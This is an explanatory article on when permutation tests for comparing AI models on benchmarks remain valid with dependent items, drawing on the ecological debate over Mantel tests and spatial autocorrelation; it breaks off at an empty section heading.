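# Permutation tests for comparing AI models on benchmarks with dependent items

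## What does a permutation test on benchmark scores assume?

A permutation test is a way to judge whether a difference in data could easily have come about by chance. The analyst rearranges the data in ways that should not matter if only chance were at work, then counts how often a rearrangement gives a result at least as extreme as the real one. The method goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *Randomization Inference*, Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) retell his 1935 example of a colleague who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had been poured first. Fisher served eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so a taster who cannot tell the difference sorts them all correctly with probability 1/70.

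AI researchers use the same method on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of items, each a question or a task, and every model being compared gets a score on every item, either 1 or 0 for right or wrong, or marks on a finer scale. One model nearly always has the higher average, but some gap would appear even between equally good models, because the items are only a sample of those that could have been written and many models answer differently from run to run. In *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (2000), Yeh recommended permutation tests in language processing for measures such as precision and the F-score, whose formulas are too complex for the usual tests.

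Benchmark items often come in groups, such as ten questions about one reading passage or fifty problems from one template. Ecologists have found that a related method, the Mantel test, gives far too many false positives on data from neighbouring places. Whether comparisons of AI models have the same problem depends on what the permutation test assumes.

### The sign-flip test

The paired difference d_i is model A's score minus model B's score on item i. The null hypothesis is that neither model is really better. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst rejects the null hypothesis when p is no larger than a threshold, usually 5%, called the nominal size of the test. The actual size, or type I error rate, is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A trustworthy test has an actual size no larger than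 its nominal size.

Suppose two models each answer six items, and a grader gives up to 20 points per item.

| Item | Model A | Model B | d_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | +4 |

The differences add up to 17, so the mean difference is 17/6, or 2.83 points. If the labels "A" and "B" meant nothing, the two scores on item 1 could just as well have been swapped, and d_1 would have been −5. Swapping an item's two scores flips the sign of its difference. Six items allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, and the test compares the observed mean with the means of all 64.

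If every sign is positive, the sum is 21, and making a difference negative lowers the sum by twice its size. Three patterns give a sum of 17 or more: no negative signs, a negative sign on the 1 alone, and a negative sign on the 2 alone, which is the observed pattern. Reversing every sign in these patterns gives three more, with sums of −17 or less. Six of the 64 patterns are therefore at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 6/64, or 0.094, and the analyst does not reject the null hypothesis.

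A permutation test on six items can never give much evidence, because its p-value can't fall below 2/64, or 0.031. Even if model A wins on all six, two of the 64 sign patterns (all plus and all minus) are equally extreme. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, cites this minimum as a reason to report results for groups of six tasks without a test.

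A benchmark of 1,000 items has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, too many to list. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) gives an algorithm that still finds the exact p-value for some statistics, including the difference in accuracy. Most analysts draw patterns at random instead. If k of R random patterns are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1). The added 1 counts the real data, which is also one of the patterns the null hypothesis allows.

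Leaving the real arrangement out of the count is nearly harmless for a single test with many flips. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the effect on the test's size. With k/R in place of the correct formula, a nominal 5% test has a size of 9.5% at R = 20 and 5.1% at R = 1,000. The problem is more serious with many tests, because k/R can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. A leaderboard of 50 equally good models has 1,225 pairs, and at 1,000 flips per pair about one of them would show p = 0. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, later proved that the test with random flips keeps its nominal size when the real arrangement is included in the count.

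### Why the test is exact, and on what condition

Statisticians call the sign-flip test exact because its false-positive rate stays at or below the nominal level for any number of items, whether or not the score differences are normally distributed. This guarantee requires only that, under the null hypothesis, the list (d_1, …, d_n) has the same joint distribution as (s_1 d_1, …, s_n d_n) for every choice of signs s_i = ±1. This is a form of exchangeability, meaning that a given set of rearrangements leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Ritzwoller and colleagues call the general condition the randomization hypothesis.

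With the sizes of the six differences held fixed at 5, 3, 2, 1, 6 and 4, all 64 sign patterns are equally likely if no flip changes the joint distribution. When the patterns are ranked by how far their means lie from zero, the observed pattern is equally likely to hold any rank, so it falls in the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. Ties only make the test more conservative. In this example, only two patterns reach p ≤ 0.05, so the test's actual false positive rate is 2/64, about 3%.

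The argument also requires the set of patterns to be the same whichever one was observed. Sign flips meet this requirement because applying two in a row gives another sign flip and each one undoes itself, which makes them a group in the mathematical sense. Hemerik and Goeman warn against "balanced" permutations, which exchange exactly half of each sample. These do not form a group, and tests that use them reject too many true null hypotheses.

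The condition must hold for all the differences jointly. Even if each d_i is as likely to be positive as negative, the test can fail completely. Suppose all six items concern one passage, whichever model understands the passage better does better on all six, and each model is equally likely to be that one. Neither model is better overall, and each difference is symmetric around zero. But only two of the 64 sign patterns can occur, all plus and all minus. Both give p = 0.031, so the test always rejects at the 5% level.

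Given the sizes of the score differences, their signs must behave like separate tosses of a fair coin. Independent items with symmetric differences satisfy this, but the test doesn't require full independence. For example, one passage may be so easy that the models score alike on all its questions, and another so hard that they score very differently on all of them. The sizes of the differences are then dependent, but the test is still valid as long as the signs behave like separate fair tosses. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which applies the test to eight separate portions of a data set, states the null hypothesis in the joint form and correctly adds that "independence across folds is not required".

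In some experiments, the researcher can justify a permutation test by assigning treatments at random. statlab's *Paired permutation tests* describes a laboratory that has 100 pairs of cloned cells and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which clone gets a treatment. If the treatment does nothing, the labels are arbitrary because the coin assigned them, even if the pairs resemble one another. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) reserves the name "randomization test" for cases like this, where the experimenter assigns treatments at random rather than sampling from populations. Nobody randomly decides which answer to a benchmark question counts as model A's, so we have to assume that swapping the two models' scores on any set of items would leave the joint distribution of scores unchanged. The null hypothesis must be strong enough to imply this. A null hypothesis about only the average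 effect is too weak, as *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) points out.

### Right-or-wrong scores and the McNemar test

On many benchmarks, each answer is either right or wrong, so d_i is +1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Items with d_i = 0 don't affect the test, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. Suppose A alone is right on b items and B alone on c items. The sum of the differences is b − c, and under random sign flips the number of +1s has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The permutation test is then the exact McNemar test, and its p-value is the probability that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least |b − c|.

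If model A alone is right on 60 items of a 1,000-item benchmark and model B alone on 40, A leads by two percentage points. A hundred tosses of a fair coin split 60–40 or more unevenly with probability 0.057, so the lead just misses significance at the 5% level. The other 900 items, on which the models are both right or both wrong, don't affect the p-value.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this test to compare the model with Llama 3.1 8B on lemmatization, the task of finding a word's dictionary form. The unit is the token, roughly a word. The paper justifies the test on the grounds that the observations are paired and their outcomes are binary. Its null hypothesis is that the models are equally likely to be right where they disagree. It goes from this to a binomial distribution without addressing independence, which the binomial also requires. Tokens from one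 sentence, or repeated uses of one word, may well favour the same model.

### The unpaired test

Another permutation test pools the scores of both models and shuffles the model labels, ignoring which scores belong to the same item. Its null hypothesis is that all the scores come from one distribution. In the six-item example, there are 924 ways to split the twelve scores into two groups of six, and 288 of them give a gap of 17 points or more. The p-value is therefore 0.31, compared with 0.094 for the sign-flip test. Some items are hard for both models, and the unpaired test treats that shared difficulty as noise.

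Analysts use it when they lack scores for each item. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions, for which only the overall accuracies were public. He rebuilt lists of right and wrong answers to match those accuracies, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. He notes that lists made this way cannot recover any real correlation between the items.

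### How current work states the assumption

Chandrahas's paper presents evalci, a software library that takes a table of scores per item and returns a confidence interval and a p-value. Its paired tests include the sign-flip test, which lists every pattern of sign flips for up to 12 items and samples patterns for more, and the McNemar test, which is exact below 25 disagreements and approximate above. He states the null hypothesis of the sign-flip test for each item separately: the two models are "exchangeable on that item". For items that share a passage, a separate function computes confidence intervals by resampling whole groups, but the standard comparison still flips items one at a time.

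Lamberti used sign flips to compare two ways of giving a model feedback on code, across 36 programming tasks. He first averaged the 13 repeated runs of each task so that repeats would not count as independent evidence. He writes that the test assumes "only the symmetry" that the null hypothesis implies for paired differences. From that symmetry, he concludes that flipping the sign of any one difference gives an equally likely data set. This follows if the tasks are independent but can fail otherwise. He nearly acknowledges this in his discussion of limitations, where he says that tasks of similar file size are closely related and that this could make all his task-level tests "somewhat optimistic".

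Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, had nine models classify 900 Reddit comments as spreading a false claim, correcting it, or neither. To compare two models, they swapped the models' predictions on each comment with probability one half and recomputed the gap in F-score, repeating this 10,000 times. They write that the procedure "requires no distributional assumptions", which is true in the sense that the scores need not follow any particular distribution. However, Phipson and Smyth, writing for geneticists, had already named independence as one of the few assumptions of a permutation test. Lee and colleagues do not discuss whether their comments are independent, even though the comments came from a pool of only 62 discussion threads about three claims, and comments in one thread share a subject, a vocabulary and often a joke.

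The choice of which units to flip can matter more than any other part of the procedure. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares ways of picking ten varied answers from a larger pool of a model's attempts, using 50 mathematics questions with 100 pools each. One method solved a share of questions that was 0.01 lower than ordinary sampling. Flipping signs question by question gives p = 0.12 for that gap, and flipping them pool by pool gives p below 0.00001. Both calculations are correct, but the first tests whether the gap would hold on other questions, which the paper rightly treats as primary, while the second tests whether it would recur with fresh pools on the same 50. *FDE-Bench* (2026) flips whole families of related tasks instead of individual items and states its exchangeability assumption "at the family level".

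Checks of the software do not settle whether the independence assumption holds. Chandrahas compared evalci's sign-flip p-values with a brute-force listing of all sign patterns, which confirms the arithmetic. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tests its confidence intervals on real items from four benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and OpenBookQA. For each item, it randomly reassigns the models' scores to model names, so that every true gap is zero, and counts how often at least one pair of models still appears to differ. This happened in between 5.0% and 7.0% of each benchmark's 200 reassignments, consistent with the nominal 5%. But reassigning the scores separately for each item makes the signs independent by construction. If ten questions about one passage had all favoured the same model in the original data, the reassignment would have removed that pattern.

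## Why do Mantel tests reject too often under spatial autocorrelation?

Ecologists learned from the Mantel test how badly a permutation test can fail on dependent data. Nathan Mantel introduced the test in 1967 to check whether cancer cases that are close together in space are also close together in time. It compares two sets of distances between the same units, and Mantel claimed that it would work for any two such sets. Biologists now use it to check, for example, whether populations in different environments also differ genetically. Their data usually have spatial autocorrelation, which means that measurements at nearby places tend to be alike. When both variables are spatially autocorrelated, the test often finds an association between them even if they are unrelated.

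### The simple and the partial test

Suppose a researcher measures temperature, x, and the frequency of a gene, y, at n sites. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe the simple Mantel test in four steps:

1. For every pair of sites i and j, compute the distances D^x_ij = |x_i − x_j| and D^y_ij = |y_i − y_j|.
2. Multiply the two distances for each pair and add up the products. The sum is large when sites that differ a lot in x also differ a lot in y.
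3. Shuffle the x values among the sites at random, recompute D^x and the sum, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Compare the real sum with the shuffled ones to get a p-value.

The shuffle moves whole sites rather than single distances. Fifty sites have 1,225 pairwise distances, and the 49 that involve a given site all depend on that site's value. Shuffling whole sites preserves this dependence. Software usually rescales the sum to a correlation coefficient, Mantel's r, which does not change the p-value.

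In 1986, Smouse and colleagues proposed the partial Mantel test, which adds a third matrix. To control for location, researchers usually fill it with the geographic distances D^s. The test statistic is the partial correlation

r_xy·s = (r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)),

where r_xy is the correlation between the entries of D^x and D^y, and r_xs and r_ys are their correlations with D^s. This equals the correlation between what is left of D^x and D^y after a straight-line regression of each on D^s. The shuffling works as before. Most users came to regard the partial test as the safe choice for spatial data.

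### What the shuffling destroys

In an extreme case, eight sites lie in two valleys, four in each. Temperature and gene frequency are each constant within a valley and independent of each other. Sites in the same valley are at distance zero in both variables, while all pairs of sites from different valleys share one temperature distance and one gene-frequency distance. The two distance matrices are therefore proportional, and Mantel's r is exactly 1 whatever the temperatures and gene frequencies are, as long as both differ between the valleys.

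A shuffle can match this only if it keeps the four equal temperatures together in one valley. As with Fisher's eight cups, there are 70 possible arrangements, and two of them keep the four together, so p = 2/70, or 0.029. The test rejects at the 5% level every time because the eight sites provide only two independent observations of each variable, and two points always lie on a line.

Real landscapes change more gradually, but Guillot and Rousset describe the same mechanism. If sites i and j are close together, |x_i − x_j| and |y_i − y_j| both tend to be small, even when x and y are independent. After a shuffle, site j holds a value x_k from another site. The first factor in the product is now |x_i − x_k|, which no longer tends to be small when |y_i − y_j| is. The shuffle breaks any link between x and y, as it should, but it also destroys the spatial structure of x. The researcher then compares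 the real r with values typical of two variables when one has no spatial structure. Those values vary too little, because r varies more between two smooth surfaces, which have only a few hills and hollows each and often line up, or fail to, by chance.

*Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) studies a related test, which relabels the members of a network to see whether one kind of tie predicts another. In one simulated condition, the relabelled data understated the variance of the statistic by 40 to 45%, and the nominal 5% test rejected 15.5% of true null hypotheses. A rough calculation gives a similar rate. If the variance is understated by 45%, a cut-off meant to lie 1.96 standard deviations from zero lies only 1.45 true standard deviations away, and a normal variable falls beyond that distance in either direction about 15% of the time.

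The network test can also reject too rarely. It adjusts for other variables, so the relabelled data should have the same autocorrelation as the part of the predictor that those variables don't explain. In the condition with too many rejections, the unexplained part had an autocorrelation of 0.38, while the raw predictor's was only 0.18. When the raw predictor was more autocorrelated than the unexplained part (0.27 against 0.07), the test rejected in only 1.1% to 2.7% of cases.

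The p-value from a Mantel test is still meaningful in such cases, but for a different null hypothesis. Guillot and Rousset write that the test implicitly rejects the absence of spatial structure, not the independence of x and y. *Terrain-Surface-Area Cover from LiDAR* (2026) draws the same distinction for laser surveys of vegetation, where some pulses produce a return and others do not. Shuffling these outcomes among the pulse locations gives an exact test of whether they are scattered at random. It does not test whether the average rate of returns is constant across the terrain, because the average can be constant even when returns are strongly clustered. The paper attributes the problem to the shuffling scheme rather than the statistic, since the same statistic is well calibrated once the null distribution has the right covariance.

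### How large the error is

Guillot and Rousset measured the error on simulated data. In a study area one unit wide, they generated x and y as independent Gaussian random fields, which are random surfaces whose values at any set of sites follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance between two sites at distance h was exp(−h/κ), where the scale κ determines how smooth the surface is. With κ = 0, there is no autocorrelation. With κ = 0.3, the correlation between two sites is 0.72 at a distance of 0.1 and nearly zero at a distance of 1. With κ = 0.7, the correlations at those distances are 0.87 and 0.24.

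They observed each pair of surfaces at 50 or 200 irregularly spaced sites, simulated 200 data sets for each value of κ, and used 10,000 permutations per test. Both the simple and the partial test rejected at about the nominal rate when κ was zero, but too often when it was above zero. At κ = 0.7 and 50 sites, tests at the nominal 5% level rejected in 25% to 40% of data sets, and with 200 sites the rate reached 55%. A rate of 40% from 200 data sets has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small compared with the excess over 5%. The four versions of the partial test permute slightly different quantities, but they gave nearly the same p-values.

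A scale of 0.7 is extreme, since even the most distant sites remain correlated. Guillot and Rousset therefore repeated the exercise with a design from a published study of *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, in Cameroon. They used the real elevations of the study's 196 sites, spread across 500 by 500 kilometres, and simulated an unrelated response with the autocorrelation the study had estimated for infection rates. The scale was 0.7 degrees of latitude or longitude, which is about 78 kilometres, or less than a sixth of the width of the area. The partial Mantel test still found a significant effect of elevation in 27.5% of 200 simulations.

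Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, used the same kind of random field but varied the scales of x and y separately between 0 and 1. With 50 sites, the error rate rose clearly above 5% once both scales exceeded about 0.2. At a scale of 1 for both variables, it was about 40% for the simple test and 30% for the partial test. For an extension that regresses one distance matrix on several others, the error rate grew with the number of autocorrelated predictors, to about 55% at a scale of 0.7.

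### When the simple test is valid

In the simulations by Quilodrán and colleagues, the error rate stayed below 5% when only one of the two variables was autocorrelated, however smooth that variable was. This is because Mantel's r depends only on which x value is paired with which y value, so shuffling x among the sites gives the same set of r values as shuffling y. If y has no spatial structure, shuffling it doesn't destroy any, and the null distribution is correct even if x is very smooth.

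Guillot and Rousset's condition is that both variables must be stationary and at least one must be free of autocorrelation. A variable is stationary if its statistical behaviour is the same everywhere in the study area. Two variables that both rise from south to north are not stationary, and they will be correlated even if their departures from the trend are pure noise. Guillot and Rousset doubt that biologists can often assume the condition holds when both variables were measured in the field.

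Geneticists often use the test differently, to check whether genetic differences grow with geographic distance. In this case only the genetic data are random, and under the null hypothesis they have no spatial structure that a shuffle could destroy. Accordingly, *Is the Mantel correlogram powerful enough to be useful in ecological analysis?* (Borcard and Legendre, 2012) reports correct error rates for a version of the test that looks for structure in a single variable at a range of distances.

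### Why controlling for distance does not help

The partial test kept its nominal size in Guillot and Rousset's simulations when the only spatial structure was a straight-line trend across the area. Autocorrelation is harder to remove. With ten valleys instead of two, the matrix of geographic distances would show which sites share a valley and which valleys are neighbours, but not which valleys are warm. Regressing D^x on D^s removes the average tendency of temperature differences to grow with distance, but it leaves the pattern of warm and cold valleys in the residuals. The shuffle then destroys that pattern, as it does in the simple test.

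In the condition where the partial test did worst, the average partial correlation was only 0.005. The statistic was almost centred on zero, so the false positives came from its spread. An average correlation therefore can't show whether the test's p-values are right. *Spurious correlations and inference in landscape genetics* (2010), by Cushman and Landguth, defends the partial test using simulations of how genes spread through a landscape. Simple correlations with candidate explanations were often spurious, whereas an approach using partial Mantel tests identified the true process. Guillot and Rousset object that the paper reports average correlation coefficients but no error rates, which are needed to check the p-values. All of its simulations also used a single map, made for black bears in northern Idaho.

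### The dispute with Legendre and Fortin

The most prominent defence came from Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin, who wrote in a 2010 review that permutation tests on spatially structured data, including Mantel tests, "all have correct levels of type I error". Their evidence was a set of simulations that Legendre, Borcard and Peres-Neto had published in 2005. Guillot and Rousset could not fully reconstruct these simulations, but concluded that the simulated data either had no autocorrelation or were autocorrelated only over distances much shorter than the width of the study area.

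The second possibility is plausible, because Quilodrán and colleagues also saw no clear excess of false positives at short scales. But their result is weak evidence that the test is safe there, because with 200 simulations per condition, an error rate of 7% is hard to tell apart from one of 5%.

Legendre and Fortin had also advised researchers to reserve Mantel tests for hypotheses that can only be stated in terms of distances. Guillot and Rousset replied that this advice does not identify any conditions under which the partial test is valid. They computed the distances in their simulations from values at individual sites, so a hypothesis about those distances is still a hypothesis about how the values are distributed.

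In *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015) wrote that it is incorrect to use the test to detect spatial structure or to control for it. They too found that regression on geographic distances leaves spatial structure in the residuals. Unlike Guillot and Rousset, they mainly argued that the test's null hypothesis, that the values in two distance matrices are unrelated, is not the same as the independence of two variables. They also showed that the test has less power to detect spatial structure than a method that models the structure directly. A Molecular Ecologist blog post about the paper, *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?*, advises readers to stop using them.

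By 2015, both sides agreed that researchers should not use Mantel tests to relate two autocorrelated variables. They still disagreed about whether the test is safe for questions that are about distances themselves. A simulation by Quilodrán and colleagues suggests that it is not. They simulated two species that evolved independently for 100 generations, each in 12 populations arranged in a row, and compared the species' matrices of F_ST. This measure of genetic differentiation is defined only for pairs of populations, so the hypothesis is about distances. The Mantel test rejected too often when neighbouring populations exchanged migrants in both species, but not when they did so in only one species or in neither. As with ordinary variables, at least one of the two data sets must be free of autocorrelation. Guillot and Rousset expect the same problem with any form of autocorrelation, including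 the resemblance between species that share ancestors.

### Do more sites make the error better or worse?

Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure* that both tests reject too often. In their simulations, the error decreased as the number of sites grew from 100 to 400, whereas Guillot and Rousset's simulations showed it increasing between 50 and 200 sites.

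The likely reason is that the two teams simulated autocorrelation differently. Guillot and Rousset made the correlation between two sites depend on the distance between them, and added more sites within the same area. Crabot and colleagues linked neighbouring sites in a network and set each site's value to ρ times the average of its neighbours' values, plus random noise, with ρ up to 0.8. When they added sites, neighbours were closer together, so the correlation extended over a shorter distance and the map contained a larger number of nearly independent patches.

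A theorem by Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, supports this explanation. It concerns the sample covariance between two independent fields, which is simpler than Mantel's r. For large n, its variance is approximately

(1/(n−1)²) Σ_i Σ_j C_x(i, j) C_y(i, j),

where C_x(i, j) is the covariance between the x values at sites i and j, and C_y(i, j) is the same for y. The n terms with i = j are what independent data would give, and the rest are the effect of autocorrelation. If each site is correlated with at most K others, the true variance is at most K + 1 times the variance under independence, no matter how many sites there are. In a fixed area, by contrast, every new site is correlated with all the old ones. Suppose the product of the two correlations averages 0.1 over all pairs. The true variance is then about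 6 times the variance under independence with 50 sites, and about 21 times with 200.

The theorem explains why the error need not grow in the network design, but not why it shrinks. A second effect may explain the shrinking. Crabot and colleagues found that autocorrelation also raised the average Mantel's r above zero, especially with many variables. Neighbouring sites cause this shift because they are close in both matrices. As a network gains sites, the share of pairs that are neighbours falls in proportion to 1/n, while the random spread of r falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift shrinks relative to the spread. Neither team has run the other's design, so this explanation remains untested.

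If this explanation is right, adding sites helps only when they add new independent patches. For a benchmark, that would mean adding new passages rather than more questions about the old ones.

### Repairs

The easiest proposed fix is a stricter threshold. Since the simple Mantel test has an error rate of up to about 40%, eight times the nominal 5%, Quilodrán and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by eight, and by six for the partial test. This probably isn't conservative, although they call it that. If the statistic is normal and centred on zero, and the only problem is that the shuffled values spread too little, a two-sided test that rejects 40% of the time at the 5% level would still reject 24% of the time at a threshold of 0.05/8. Reducing this to 5% would require a threshold of about five in a million, which no test with 10,000 permutations can reach.

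Another approach dispenses with shuffling and corrects the sample size in an ordinary test of correlation. Clifford and colleagues proposed it in 1989 and Dutilleul refined it in 1993. Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016), in *SpatialPack*, describe a software version. The test first estimates the variance of the correlation coefficient r between x and y as

σ_r² = tr(BΣ_x BΣ_y) / (tr(BΣ_x) tr(BΣ_y)),

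where Σ_x and Σ_y are the estimated covariance matrices of the two variables, B is the matrix that subtracts the mean, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The effective sample size is M = 1 + 1/σ_r². The analyst then compares F = (M − 2)r²/(1 − r²) with an F distribution with 1 and M − 2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose r = 0.3 at 200 sites. If the sites were independent, F would be 19.6 and p about 0.00002. If autocorrelation reduces the effective sample size to 30, F is 2.8 and p is 0.11. When either variable has equal variances across sites and no autocorrelation, the formula gives M = n, which matches the condition for the simple Mantel test to be valid. The effective sample size of a mean is a different quantity that involves only one variable. *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (2026) notes that it falls to 1 when all sites are perfectly correlated.

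The corrected test assumes normal data with constant means and requires a value at each site. Guillot and Rousset say it would need further work to handle distances that are not calculated from such values. They also recommend regression models that include the autocorrelation explicitly, which should be valid at least in large samples but can fail in smaller ones. In *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression*, Wi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found error rates of 10% to 20% for parametric tests at the nominal 5% level, and some tests rejected too often even when the model was correct.

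Other repairs still permute the data, but in ways that preserve their spatial structure. In a shift permutation, the analyst slides the whole map of x over the map of y by a random distance in a random direction. Nearby x values stay together, and only their alignment with y changes. Part of the shifted map no longer overlaps the map of y, and the standard solution is to wrap that part around to the opposite side. This creates a seam where values from opposite ends of the map meet. The real data have no such seam, so they are not exchangeable with the shifted data.

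Mrkvička and colleagues compared wrapping with two alternatives. One uses only a central window, so that the shifted map always covers it. The other uses whatever overlap remains after each shift, and rescales the statistic because a smaller overlap makes it more variable. They simulated 1,000 pairs of independent fields on a square one unit wide, with 100 sites each. In the table, s is the scale of the autocorrelation, and the last column gives the power to detect one moderately strong relationship between the fields.

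| Treatment of edges | Error rate, s = 0.001 | Error rate, s = 0.2 | Error rate, s = 0.5 | Power, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap around | 4.3% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 62.1% |
| Central window only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 12.2% |
| Overlap, rescaled | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 60.7% |

The rescaled version is the best compromise here, with nearly the power of wrapping and much less of its error. Its false positive rate of 6.9% is still slightly too high, and Mrkvička and colleagues acknowledge that none of the shift methods is strictly exchangeable. They also tried cutting the map into blocks and permuting those, which worked less well. In soil data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, acidity and nitrogen appeared related with wrapping (p = 0.018) but not with the rescaled version (p = 0.578). Wi and colleagues have since proved that, for the sample covariance, the rescaled test's false positive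 rate approaches the nominal level as the study area grows.

Shuffling as usual but limiting how far each value can move can produce far too many false positives, even when the data are fully exchangeable (*Monte Carlo testing*, 2026). This happens because two short moves in a row can add up to a long one, so the permitted permutations do not form a group. The paper restores the guarantee on false positives by combining two random permutations, each limited to half the permitted distance.

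Shift permutations for the Mantel test require at least one variable on a regular grid. For irregular sites, Crabot and colleagues adapted Moran spectral randomization. The analyst first specifies which sites count as neighbours. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are map patterns v_1, v_2, ..., which range from broad gradients to fine alternations between neighbours. Any variable x, once centred and standardized, is a weighted sum of these patterns, where the weights are the correlations between x and each v_i. In its strictest form, the method randomly flips the signs of the weights and keeps their sizes. Moran's index, a standard measure of autocorrelation, depends only on the squares of the weights, so every randomized map is as autocorrelated as the original. This resembles the sign-flip test, except that it flips patterns that span the whole map instead of single observations.

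The Mantel test then had an error rate close to 5% in every scenario that Crabot and colleagues tried, provided it used the correct network of neighbours. The rate was 11.5% with a wrong network and fell to 4.9% when a selection procedure chose among five candidate networks. However, the five always included the correct network, which a researcher with real data can't be sure of.

A significant correlation can lose its significance when the test accounts for autocorrelation. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) applies a different resampling method, which preserves the autocorrelation, to André-Michel Guerry's nineteenth-century French statistics. The correlation between literacy and military desertion had a p-value of 0.000 under the standard test and 0.106 with this method. The correlation between literacy and commerce remained significant, at p = 0.017.

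Moran spectral randomization works only for continuous variables. Crabot and colleagues exclude counts, categories and binary data, so the method could not randomize the right-or-wrong scores of a typical benchmark.

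## Which hypothesis does item dependence affect?

Under the sharp null, two models have the same distribution of scores on every item. Under the average null, they need only have the same mean score over the population of items, so each may be better on some of them. When items share passages or templates, the sign-flip test remains valid under the sharp null, with one exception, but it can reject far too often under the average null.

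### Two copies of one model

Suppose an evaluator runs one model twice on the same benchmark and labels the two sets of answers A and B. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, is 1, so the two runs give different answers. The sharp null is true because both sets come from the same model. To make the items as alike as possible, let the benchmark be 1,000 copies of one question, which the model answers correctly 60% of the time. On each copy, the probability that only A is right is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that only B is right is the same. The model answers each copy independently, so a win for A on one copy doesn't make a win for A on the next more likely. The signs therefore behave like separate tosses of a fair coin, and the test is exact.

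When the items are held fixed, the two scores on each item are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Answers to different items are also independent of each other, so an analyst can swap the scores on any number of items at once without changing the joint distribution of all the scores. This is the exchangeability that the test requires, and it holds no matter how alike the items are or how anyone chose them.

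The raw scores can still be strongly dependent, because both copies do well on an easy passage and badly on a hard one. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty, so ICC(D) is zero even when the ICC of the raw scores is high. The Mantel test is valid for a similar reason when only one of its two variables is autocorrelated.

The sharp null is realistic when an evaluator wants to know whether a software update changed a model's answers, or whether two companies are hosting the same model. It is almost certainly false for two different models, since they are bound to differ on some question. At temperature 0, where a model ideally gives the same answer every time, a single disagreement disproves it. People who compare different models usually want to know which is better on average, so they need a test that is valid under the average null.

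### Advantages that vary between clusters

Now suppose two different models, A and B, answer questions from a large population of templates. On half of the templates, A is right 70% of the time and B 50%, and on the other half the figures are reversed. Both models average 60% over the population, so the average null is true.

A benchmark author picks ten templates at random and generates 100 items from each. If seven of the ten happen to come from the family that suits A, A's expected lead is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. The models disagree on about 500 of the 1,000 items, and A wins about 290 of those. Flipping each item independently then gives a p-value of about 0.0004.

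Such a benchmark is not rare, because ten templates split 7–3 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 0.34. Over all possible splits, the nominal 5% test rejects about half the time. The small p-value is good evidence that A would also lead on new items from the same ten templates, but poor evidence about other templates, because the benchmark contains only ten independent draws from the population of templates.

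The false positives arise when the advantage varies between clusters and the benchmark also takes several items from each cluster. If the author drew 1,000 items from 1,000 different templates, about 500 would suit each model, give or take 16. Each difference would be +1 or −1 with probability 0.25 each, independently of the rest, so the test would be exact again even though the advantage still varied between templates.

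A formula separates the two ways in which paired differences can become correlated. Let δ_i be A's expected lead on item i, averaged over all the answers the models might give. For two items i and j from the same cluster,

Cov(d_i, d_j) = Cov(δ_i, δ_j) + E[Cov(d_i, d_j | items i and j)].

The first term on the right comes from the choice of items. It is positive if knowing that A has an advantage on item i makes an advantage on item j more likely. In the template example it is 0.2² = 0.04. Each difference has a variance of 0.5, so ICC(D) is only 0.08, but with 100 items per template this is enough to produce the false positives. The second term comes from randomness in the answers, and it is zero if the models answer each item independently.

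Lamberti's code-feedback experiment contains an extreme case of the first term, because the 13 runs of each task are in effect 13 copies of the same item. For one model, qwen3-coder, the differences in correctness had an ICC of up to 0.95 within a task, so nearly all of their variation was between tasks. If the kind of feedback made no difference on any task, flipping single runs would still give an exact test. But Lamberti wanted to know the average effect over a population of tasks, and only flipping whole tasks is valid for that.

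### Randomness shared within a run

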